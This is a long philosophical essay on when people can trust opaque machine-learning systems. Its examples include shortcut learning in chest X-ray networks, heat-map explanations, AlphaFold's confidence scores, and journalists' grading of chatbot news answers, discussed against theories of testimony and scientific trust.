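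The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Those outside a person's perspective prevent a justified true belief from being knowledge, while those in her own mind reduce or remove her justification. Opacity tends to hide a shortcut, such as recognising the hospital, from the doctor who uses the network, so the shortcut remains a defeater of the first kind. Her belief may stay justified, but only because she has not found out about the shortcut.

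A shortcut can mislead a doctor even when it is good evidence. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in inpatients than in emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%). If the network gives inpatients higher scores because of the machine that took their X-rays, a doctor who has already considered which ward the patient is on will count that evidence again when she uses the network's score.

### Being in a position to know

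In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that reliability is too low a standard. If only 2% of patients have a disease, a program that almost never reports it will nearly always be right, even if its outputs have little to do with who is ill. Vandenburgh proposes a stronger condition, that a network deserves trust only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

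On this account, knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning that the person could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but would have been wrong a minute later. Similarly, a court may know only that one company runs 80% of the buses in a city. That company's bus probably caused a given bus crash, but the court would believe this even if another company's bus had caused it. A COVID-19 detector that relies on the space above a patient's shoulders has a similar problem, because a healthy patient in the same position might have received the same result.

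Safety also depends on where people use the network. Vandenburgh imagines a detector that mistakes SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. Where SARS is very rare, the mistake hardly matters. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even the detector's correct COVID-19 results are unsafe, because the person tested could easily have been someone with SARS.

This condition explains what is wrong with a correct answer that comes from a token, but it brings back a form of the generality problem, because someone has to decide which alternatives are close enough to count. Vandenburgh suggests counting those whose probability is above some threshold, and grants that nobody has yet worked out a formal measure of closeness for machine learning. If the threshold is very low, even a good laboratory test can't give knowledge, because it sometimes fails at random. Vandenburgh accepts that a belief based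 on a reliable network can be justified, but disagrees with reliabilists about whether justification is enough to act on and to stop looking for more evidence.

Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a claim that turns out to be false. In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that when this risk is greater, scientists who use opaque models to explain and understand the world need both stronger outside validation of the model and more transparency about its inferences.

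The same reasoning can be applied to a hospital. A network that only moves X-rays up a radiologist's queue does little harm when it is wrong, while one that decides who goes home could do a great deal. The second clearly needs more testing, but it is less clear why it needs more transparency, since a critic could ask for still more testing instead.

### Finding shortcuts from outside

The critic has good evidence, because researchers found most of these shortcuts without reading a network's parameters. Zech's team compared hospitals and varied the disease rates, DeGrave's team moved markers, and Cooke's team added diseases.

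Researchers can look for shortcuts before they train a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "shortcut detectives", networks that each detect one irrelevant property, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate a collection's COVID-positive images from its negative ones, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

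A test at another hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both of their X-ray collections. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both, a network could use sex to score well without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of COVID-19, even though half of it remained in the outside test.

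Zech's team give a more worrying example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It could then score well at every hospital and still fail in the emergency department, where patients don't have tubes yet. A test on untreated patients would reveal this, but only if somebody thought to run it. Looking inside the network, or at an explanation of its output, might suggest which test to run.

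### What a heat map depends on

The usual explanation of an image network's output is a heat map. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures, for each pixel, how much the network's score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a unit that doubles its first input and subtracts its second, the gradient is (2, −1). Different weights would give a different map, as they should if the map is to explain this particular network.

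Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether popular heat maps depend on a network's weights at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images but does no better than chance on new ones. If a map explains what a network has learned about the images, it should therefore look different from the map for a network trained on the correct labels.

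When the network's weights were randomised, maps from the plain gradient and from a method called GradCAM changed as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. The maps that hardly changed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained network.

Other methods gave mixed results. One multiplies the gradient by the input, so the unit above would get the map (2, 1) for the input (1, −1). Wherever the input is 0, the map is also 0, whatever the weights are, so a white digit on a black background will always produce a map in the shape of the digit. In a test with a photograph of a bird, people could still make out the bird in the map after several parts of the network had been randomised, although the map no longer matched the original map in which pixels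 counted for the answer and which counted against it.

Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network, not that it identifies what the network used. Even a map that correctly marks an irrelevant feature doesn't prove that the answer is unsafe. Vandenburgh gives the example of a program that determines whether *x* is 0 or 1 but also receives an irrelevant number *y*, which is also 0 or 1. It calculates *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs "1" if the result is above 0.5. When *x* is 1 the result is 1 or 1.3, and when *x* is 0 it is 0, so *y* can change the result but never the answer.

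### Clinicians and a biased network

Even an accurate heat map helps only if people draw the right conclusion from it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) with 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease.

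Participants judged two cases without help and six with a network's predictions. The team had deliberately biased the network in three of the six. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased version, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The team randomly assigned about half of the participants to see heat maps as well as the predictions. Without help, participants were right 73.0% of the time.

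| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased network | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased network, the heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have helped somewhat, but even 7.2 points would be less than two-thirds of the loss.

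The maps correctly highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. The result is awkward for regulators because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

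Later evidence gives little reason for more optimism about heat maps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with a network's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. They worked through the three conditions in that order, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

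Other studies in the review measured what people thought of the explanations. In one, researchers randomly gave each of 118 people one of three kinds of explanation. Understanding and trust were highest among those who saw counterfactual images, which are versions of the picture altered to change the network's answer. But the participants were not experts, and people can trust an explanation without being any better at noticing errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so anything that made clinicians follow the advice more often would have improved their accuracy.

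### A use for imperfect explanations

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends explanations that researchers produce after a network has given its answer. Critics such as Cynthia Rudin object that these explanations only approximate what the network does. Oh replies that scientists often learn from simplified models that are not strictly true. They need to know roughly where the simplification fails and to test the ideas it suggests against the world.

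Oh's main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks to recognise the disease in slices of pancreas. Researchers have usually focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best network relied more on other cells and on nerve tissue. Explanations of its outputs also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce hormones. The team then measured the distances and found that fat cells were significantly closer to the islets in people with diabetes, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index.

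This is a good defence of heat maps as a source of hypotheses. DeGrave's team used them in the same way, getting the idea to edit the markers and shoulders in the X-rays from maps that highlighted them. In both studies the evidence came from the later test, and it would have been just as strong if the idea had come from elsewhere. Oh acknowledges relying on one main case and having no measure of how accurate an explanation needs to be.

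A doctor with a single X-ray and its heat map can't run a study, but she can examine the area the map highlights. If she sees signs of pneumonia there, she has her own grounds for the diagnosis. If the map highlights the lung but she sees nothing unusual, she has to rely on the network's past accuracy with patients like hers.

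## Protein structures predicted with a stated confidence

A doctor who relies on the track record of a network that reads X-rays has to decide which past cases are like her patient's. AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, gives its users some help with this problem by attaching a confidence score to each part of every shape. Biologists have also compared its predictions with a great deal of experimental data, so we can ask how far these scores make up for the fact that nobody can give the reasons behind a prediction.

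### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and the shape helps explain what the protein does. Finding a shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network built at the company DeepMind. When the paper was published, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions with known sequences.

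AlphaFold 2 takes in a protein's sequence of amino acids, the sequences of related proteins and, where they exist, a few known structures of its relatives. It predicts the position of every atom except the hydrogens. The related sequences help because two amino acids that tend to change together as proteins evolve may be neighbours in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain. Accuracy falls substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences.

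Inside the network, one table describes the related sequences and another describes pairs of amino acids. The designers built some geometry into the second table. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 5 ångströms from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 ångströms apart, so the network updates each pair using the triangles it belongs to. (An ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.) A final module turns the tables into positions for the amino acids.

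Jumper's team trained extra modules to convert the network's intermediate states into structures. For one protein, the final shape appeared within the first few layers. For a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly all its layers. These intermediate structures show when the network reached its final shape, but they give no reason to think that the protein has that shape.

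The evidence for that came from CASP, a blind competition held every two years. Its organisers use structures that experimenters have recently solved but not yet made public, so nobody can train a network on the answers. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each structure. On 3,144 newer protein chains without a close relative in the training data, the median error was 1.46 Å.

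### What the confidence score means

Calibration is the match between a network's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 90%. If it is well calibrated, about 90 are right, and if only 70 are right, it is overconfident. Someone who knows that a network is well calibrated has better evidence of its reliability than an overall success rate would provide, because each stated confidence applies to a particular answer.

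A network can be calibrated without being very useful. One that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone pick out the wrong answers. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose that half of the 100 predictions are about familiar kinds of protein and half are about unfamiliar kinds, and that 49 of the first 50 are right but only 41 of the second. The total is still 90, but a user with an unfamiliar protein should be only 82% confident. The doctor had the same problem with the pneumonia network, which did better on two hospitals combined than on either alone.

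AlphaFold 2's confidence score, the pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. *pLDDT*, a guide from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), puts scores above 90 in the highest accuracy category. The pLDDT is a prediction of another score, the lDDT, which measures agreement with an experimental structure, so a pLDDT of 90 does not mean a 90% chance of being right. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* describes the lDDT as a calculation on pairs of atoms that are close together in the experimental structure. It is the average of four shares, which are the shares of these pairs whose distance in the prediction is correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Because the score is an average, two amino acids can have the same score but different patterns of error.

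| | Within 0.5 Å | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First amino acid | 70% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 90 |
| Second amino acid | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90 |

The first has many small errors and no large ones. The second is mostly excellent, but a tenth of its distances are wrong by more than 4 Å. A pLDDT of 90 therefore predicts a degree of agreement. To turn it into a chance of being right, someone would have to choose how large an error makes a prediction wrong and then check how often errors that large occur.

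The pLDDT can still be calibrated in a related sense, if parts with a predicted score of 90 have real scores that average about 90. Jumper and colleagues checked this on 10,795 chains, and the line they fitted gives a real score of about 88.6 for a predicted 90. Individual chains scatter around the line, with a correlation of 0.76. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, also gives some true probabilities. According to EMBL-EBI, one of its outputs is the probability that two parts of a structure are within 8 Å of each other. Of 100 pairs with a probability of 0.9, about 90 should be that close.

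### Comparison with experimental data

*AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with data from X-ray crystallography, in which researchers pass X-rays through a crystal of the protein, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms to the map. The team calculated 102 maps without using the published models, because some scientists had argued that where a prediction and a published model disagree, the prediction might be the better of the two. They used AlphaFold predictions to make the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the published models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, compared with 0.56 for the predictions.

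The team also measured how far each amino acid's central carbon atom was from its position in the published model. Because proteins are flexible, the team made the same comparison between pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals.

| Confidence (pLDDT) | Median distance | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
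| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystals of the same protein | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The score is informative, since errors grow as it falls. But one in ten of the positions with very high confidence was wrong by more than the width of a carbon atom, twice the rate of such differences between crystals. At least 7% of the side chains, which branch off the backbone and often do the protein's chemical work, were clearly incompatible with the data, compared with 2% between crystals. Errors were no rarer among the 733 amino acids that the original experimenters had named in their papers, where 7% were again incompatible.

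These proteins were favourable for AlphaFold. In the sample, 86% of amino acids scored above 90, compared with 36% across human proteins. Many of the low scores in human proteins probably mark regions with no fixed shape, in which case the low score is a useful warning.

A high score can mislead even when AlphaFold does what its designers trained it to do. The protein 4E-BP2 has no fixed shape until it binds to a partner, but EMBL-EBI reports that AlphaFold 2 confidently predicts the bound shape, which was in its training data. Jumper and colleagues explain that they trained the network to produce the structure most likely to appear in the public database of experimental structures. The prediction is correct by that standard but wrong for a biologist who wants to know what the protein looks like by itself. High scores for two compact sections of a protein also don't mean that AlphaFold has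 placed them correctly relative to each other, because pLDDT measures confidence only in local structure.

Recent tests of AlphaFold 3 have had mixed results. *The MODNAP benchmark set for modeling ribose-based modified nucleic acid* reports errors typically below 2 Å around chemically modified parts of DNA and RNA. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, got worse results when they damaged the sequences of 200 proteins by replacing amino acids with very different ones, mostly near the middle of the chain. AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins, on average, when 40% of the sequence was changed. Its average confidence with 20% changed was 0.62, above the 0.6 that researchers commonly treat as high.

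Feldman and colleagues compared each new prediction with AlphaFold 3's original one and did not make the damaged proteins in a laboratory, so the true shape of most of them is unknown. Their best evidence is a smaller test on 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch between folds. They altered the parts known to cause the switch, and the predictions hardly changed. The team suspects that AlphaFold 3 relies on memorised structures. But its predictions changed just as little for proteins with no close relative in its training data. Simple memorisation would not explain that, although distant relatives can share a fold.

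### Leads and findings

Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses. Duede (2022) gives a philosophical argument for this approach in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*. Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which scientists arrive at an idea, from the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. A chemist can get an idea from a dream, as long as the evidence for it comes from elsewhere. Duede argues that opacity is harmless when scientists use a network's output only as a lead, but becomes a problem when they treat it as a finding in its own right.

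Duede's main example comes from the mathematics of knots, which are closed loops in space. Mathematicians describe a knot by quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some of these come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Others come from algebra, such as a whole number called the signature. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds and looked for it in four steps:

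1. They trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for guessing, so there was probably something to find.
2. They calculated how sensitive the network was to each measurement. Three stood out, and a new network that received only those three did equally well.
3. The mathematicians combined the three into a new quantity, the slope. A simple linear formula based on the slope alone also reached 78%, so they no longer needed the network.
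4. They conjectured that twice the signature differs from the slope by less than *c*₁*V* + *c*₂, where *V* is the volume of the space around the knot and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants.

The conjecture was false, although it agreed with several large collections of knots. The team constructed counterexamples, then proved a different version in which the difference is at most *cV*/*r*³, where *c* is a constant and *r* measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. When *r* is very small, this limit is large enough to allow the counterexamples to the first version.

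Anyone who can follow the proof can justify the theorem without referring to the network. A critic might say that the second step made the network less opaque, so the example doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Duede replies that this step concerned only the inputs, which everyone could already read, and that the team could have found the three measurements by trying different combinations. The false conjecture also supports Duede's distinction, because its agreement with a huge number of cases was a good reason to look for a proof but wasn't enough to establish the conjecture.

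Crystallographers use AlphaFold in a similar way. Their X-ray measurements lack part of the information needed to calculate a map of the protein, and they can supply it by starting from a model that resembles the protein. *AlphaFold two years on* describes cases where predictions worked as starting models after every model derived from known structures had failed. Crystallographers then use the X-ray data to find where the prediction was wrong.

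When researchers test every lead, a low success rate wastes time and money but doesn't leave them with false beliefs. Feldman and colleagues note that proteins designed with AlphaFold's help can look well folded on a computer and still fail in the laboratory. If only 10 of 100 such designs bind to their target, a laboratory that tests all 100 will know which 10 they are.

Duede's argument leaves out a less visible way that leads can do damage. If a network gives a good design a low score, researchers may never make it, and no experiment will reveal the mistake. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's confidence picked out the most accurate structure at most 35% of the time. A laboratory that used this score to decide what to test could throw away many of its best candidates.

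### Structures that nobody will check

According to Terwilliger and colleagues, predicted structures are available for 200 million protein sequences. That is about 2,000 for every protein whose structure experimenters had determined by 2021, so most of the predictions will probably never be tested by experiment. A biologist who bases a conclusion on one of them is using it as a finding. Duede cites protein folding as an example of how opacity prevents this use from being justified, because nobody can evaluate the network's internal reasons. Duede also holds that a record of success usually falls short of what scientific disciplines require.

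This is too strict if the biologist claims no more than the record supports. She can say that an amino acid with a score above 90 is probably within 2 Å of its predicted position, and cite Terwilliger's figures as her premise. Whether that is good enough depends on what she wants to do. Terwilliger and colleagues point out that an error of 1.1 Å may hardly matter for comparing distantly related proteins, since their structures often differ by 2 or 3 Å, but could spoil an attempt to work out how a drug fits into a protein. If she surveys a million positions, she can allow for a tenth of them being badly wrong without knowing which, but she can't do that when she relies on the one position where the drug is supposed to bind.

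The unchecked proteins probably differ from the checked ones, which would weaken her premise. Crystallographers can check only proteins that form crystals, and AlphaFold's confidence scores were unusually high for the proteins in Terwilliger's sample. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, gives more general reasons for doubt. Networks that do equally well on a test can behave very differently in use, and cases that are rare in the test data may be more common in use. These are good reasons to limit the conclusion to proteins like those already checked, but the record is still evidence about those proteins.

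### Instruments and experts

Duede argues that trust in a network differs from the trust scientists place in other things they can't check for themselves, starting with instruments. Some instruments, such as a Geiger counter, work because a physical process connects them to what they measure. Users don't have to understand the process. Galileo, for example, improved his telescopes before anyone had an adequate theory of lenses. But users do need good reason to think the process exists, and tests of the conditions under which it works. Other instruments, such as computer simulations, work by carrying out a procedure, and users' trust in them depends on scientists knowing the principles behind that procedure.

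A network is a mathematical function, so no physical process connects its output directly to a protein in a cell. Nobody knows what principles its procedure follows. An early astronomer could test a telescope on a distant tower and expect it to work on a more distant one, because light would pass through the lens in the same way. Feldman's results suggest that AlphaFold's users can't so easily infer from its past successes that it will work on new cases. As Feldman's team ruined the sequence, AlphaFold 3 kept predicting nearly the same shape, even though its prediction should have changed.

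Relying on a network also differs from trusting an expert. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician has proved it, without being able to follow the proof. Duede regards this as acceptable only because the proof exists and other mathematicians can evaluate it. A chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. The father who believed the doctor about measles was relying on someone who had seen the spots. If there are reasons for a network's output, no one can evaluate them, so the chain never reaches grounds for the claim.

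Duede concludes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that the justification belongs to a new category that philosophers have yet to describe. The argument shows that a network differs from both an instrument, such as a telescope, and an expert, such as a mathematician, but it is less clear that a new category is needed. A biologist's trust in AlphaFold rests on blind tests, comparisons with X-ray data and a list of known failures. This is ordinary evidence about a source's reliability, of the kind used in computational reliabilism, and it ultimately depends on crystallographers' experimental maps.

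### Prediction without explanation

Even if a biologist is justified in believing that a protein has the predicted shape, she may not understand why it does. Philosophers disagree about whether opacity is the reason. Emily Sullivan argues that a model can be complex and opaque and still help people understand the world. In her view, the more serious obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is Deep Patient, a network that predicts diseases from health records.

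Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, replies that a well-supported link is not enough. To understand why something happened, a person needs a largely correct explanation, such as one that gives a cause, a law or a mechanism. She must also accept it for good reasons and be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would have happened in slightly different circumstances. Suppose a network correctly predicts a thunderstorm. The forecaster can argue that the weather data were accurate and that the network turns such data into correct forecasts, so there will be a thunderstorm. This argument may justify her belief, but it gives no cause of the storm. A conventional weather simulation is also hard to follow, but scientists know it contains the laws of fluid motion because they put them there.

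Beisbart allows that a network might contain an explanation that nobody has noticed. In one study, researchers trained a network on the orbits of the planets and recovered Newton's law of gravitation from it. But they had built two of Newton's other laws into the network, which Beisbart describes as "explanation in, explanation out". Researchers can also vary a network's inputs to see which ones affect the output. If altering one item in the records changed Deep Patient's prediction, that item might be a cause of the disease. It might equally be a side effect of a cause that the records leave out, and a researcher would already need to know something about the disease to tell which.

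Much of the disagreement is about what "understanding" means. Beisbart accepts that opaque networks can reveal connections and help scientists build explanations, but says Sullivan's examples do not concern explanations of why something actually happened. Beisbart has the better argument on that narrower question, because a network could track every correlation between symptoms and diseases without anyone learning why a particular patient is ill.

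A biologist can use an AlphaFold prediction in an explanation even if nobody can explain the prediction itself. She can't learn from the network why a chain folds as it does, but the predicted shape may explain why a drug binds to the protein. Her explanation then depends on that shape being correct, so if the drug fits only because of one side chain, she has good reason to check that side chain against an X-ray map before relying on it.

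## Chatbot answers about the news

A biologist who doubts an AlphaFold prediction can look at its confidence score or compare it with an X-ray map. Someone who asks a chatbot how many people died in an earthquake gets a sentence like one in a news bulletin, perhaps with some links. Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) reports that 10% of people in an international survey used chatbots for news, up three percentage points in a year, and that 16% of those under 35 did.

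People often believe what others tell them without checking it, which philosophers call learning from testimony. Whether people should believe a chatbot's answers in the same way depends on how often the answers are right and on what kind of source a chatbot is.

### How journalists graded 2,709 answers

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran one of the largest tests of chatbot answers about the news, reported in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The team drew the questions from what audiences really ask, such as "Who is the Pope?", rather than choosing them to trip up the chatbots. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

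Journalists then graded 2,709 answers. They judged whether each answer was accurate, was supported by its sources, separated opinion from fact, avoided adding opinions, and gave enough context. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
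|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Excluding Gemini, about 34% of answers had at least one significant issue and about 18% had a significant sourcing issue. Gemini often wrote "according to" a broadcaster and then linked to a different site or gave no link, perhaps because it was repeating the request to use that broadcaster. The four chatbots differed little in accuracy, with significant accuracy issues in 18% to 22% of answers, so Gemini was about as accurate as the others but much harder to check.

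Some of the errors were basic. Three of the assistants named Francis as the current Pope in late May, although he had died in April. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. The error rate varied widely by question. Journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar.

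The graders worked for organisations with a stake in the result, one of which, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over its use of news content. The study also didn't grade search results or human summaries in the same way, so it doesn't show whether people would have learned more elsewhere.

### Newer tests

Chatbots were already improving. In the BBC's own part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant issue, down from 51% in a test it had run six months earlier. The models behind those answers are now several generations old. Even so, people still cite the 45% figure, as Advanced Television did in *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026).

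Tests from 2026 mostly gave more favourable results, but they used different questions and standards, so their results can't simply replace the 45%. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots and found that Gemini 3 Pro was right 93.7% of the time and GPT-5 85.0%. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a test based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

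The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Its report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, found that the chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and that none repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented old information as current, or a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Some also changed their answers from day to day.

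### Believing what one is told

Philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe a speaker. On one view, usually traced to David Hume, the hearer needs independent evidence that the speaker is reliable. The father in the measles example has such evidence, because he knows that the doctor is usually right. On the other view, from Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid, a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason not to. Its defenders point out that small children learn most of what they know from what adults tell them, long before they can check whether those adults are reliable.

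Hume's view can apply to a chatbot as it does to any other source, whether or not the chatbot is opaque. A user who knew the BBC/EBU results could have believed a chatbot about the World Cup and looked elsewhere for the death toll.

But hearers also judge a speaker as she talks. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who defends a version of Hume's view, expects them to watch for signs that the speaker is insincere or doesn't know the subject. People who are guessing often hesitate or become vague, while a chatbot's wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Journalists at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle found ChatGPT's answers convincing at first and noticed the errors only when they looked more closely. A chatbot user therefore has fewer signs to judge by than someone talking to a person, and she depends more on published tests, which may describe an older model.

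Reid's view needs a reason why a sentence deserves some trust merely because a source produced it. Reid's own reason, that people naturally tend to tell the truth, does not cover machines. In *Content Preservation* (1993), the philosopher Tyler Burge gave a reason that might. He argued that a message that makes sense probably comes from a rational source, and that rational sources generally aim at the truth.

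Language models weaken the first of these links. They learned by predicting text to write sentences that make sense, and a sentence that names the wrong Pope makes just as much sense as one that names the right Pope. A defender of Burge could reply that most of the training text came from people who were trying to tell the truth, and that companies then train their models to be accurate. That is fair, but it makes the default depend on how companies build chatbots, which we would need evidence about.

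In practice, the two views differ less than they seem to. Anyone who has read that nearly half the answers about the earthquake had significant problems has a defeater for the next such answer, so even on Reid's view she needs further support to be justified in believing it. The views still differ about a user who has never heard of these tests. On Reid's view, if it covers chatbots at all, she might have been justified in believing that Francis was still Pope, while on Hume's she was justified only if she had found the chatbot reliable before.

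### Vouching for a claim

Both views treat the speaker's words as something the hearer may or may not rely on. According to the assurance view, which Richard Moran defends in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), this leaves out part of what makes telling special, since the speaker also vouches for what she says. If the doctor tells the father that his child has measles and turns out to be wrong, he can complain to her, as he could not to a thermometer, and she then has to defend the claim or take it back.

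A chatbot can produce the words of an apology for an error, but it has no reputation or licence to lose, and it may repeat the error in its next conversation. Only a person or a company can vouch for its answers, and most companies that offer general chatbots avoid doing so. OpenAI, for example, displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information.

A company can still be held responsible for what its chatbot says. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which was contrary to the airline's policy. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him. The ruling did not depend on how the chatbot worked, so opacity is no barrier to holding a company responsible for a claim,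 which is one part of vouching. It is a barrier to the other part, defending the claim. An editor can ask a reporter for her notes, but OpenAI's engineers can't tell from ChatGPT's parameters why it named Francis.

When a chatbot summarises the news, the reader may also not see who vouched for it. Luis Jiménez of the EBU complains in an Advanced Television article that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences.

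Jennifer Lackey's objection to the assurance view is that vouching may not be what justifies the hearer's belief. A stranger who overhears the doctor in the corridor has received no assurance from her, but he seems to have as good a reason as the father to believe that the child has measles. If the doctor were incompetent, her assurance would give the father the right to complain without making the diagnosis any more likely to be correct. On Lackey's view, accountability matters because it makes speakers careful. A chatbot's makers would then need some other way to make it reliable, and users would need evidence that it had worked.

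Jumbly Grindrod, in *Computational Beliefs* (2019), argues that beliefs people form from the outputs of algorithms can be justified. The argument does not depend on treating those outputs as testimony. No person has told a traveller who follows a route-planning program that the road is open, but she may have used the program hundreds of times and rarely been misled. If her belief can be justified, so can a chatbot user's, given a similar record on similar questions. Such a record is hard to establish for news, because the traveller soon finds out whether the road was open, while most people never find out whether the death toll they read was correct.

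### Chains of answerable experts

Inkeri Koskinen thinks that science needs more than a good track record. *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) starts from a view that many philosophers of science accept. A large study may need a statistician, a chemist and a programmer, none of whom can check the others' work, so they must trust one another. On this view, trust differs from reliance because we can trust only someone who can be held accountable. I can rely on a shelf to hold my books, but I can't blame it if it collapses.

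The argument then runs as follows:

1. Scientists who can't check each other's contributions need relationships of trust.
2. Only agents who can answer for what they do are fit to be trusted.
3. Some AI systems now make contributions that nobody can check, because the systems are essentially opaque.
4. These systems are not agents who can answer for anything, and no human can answer for their contributions in their place.
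5. So the accepted account of how scientists can depend on one another does not cover science that uses such systems.

The conclusion is about the theory and leaves open whether the science is sound. One could avoid this conclusion by giving up step 1 and saying that well-tested reliance is enough. That would be a large concession for philosophers who think that science depends on trust.

Uwe Peters disputes step 4 in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). He argues that developers can be responsible for an opaque system's processing, and that methods for explaining its outputs can supply reasons that others can examine. He adds that scientists always draw conclusions that go beyond their evidence, so demanding full transparency from AI holds it to a higher standard than human research.

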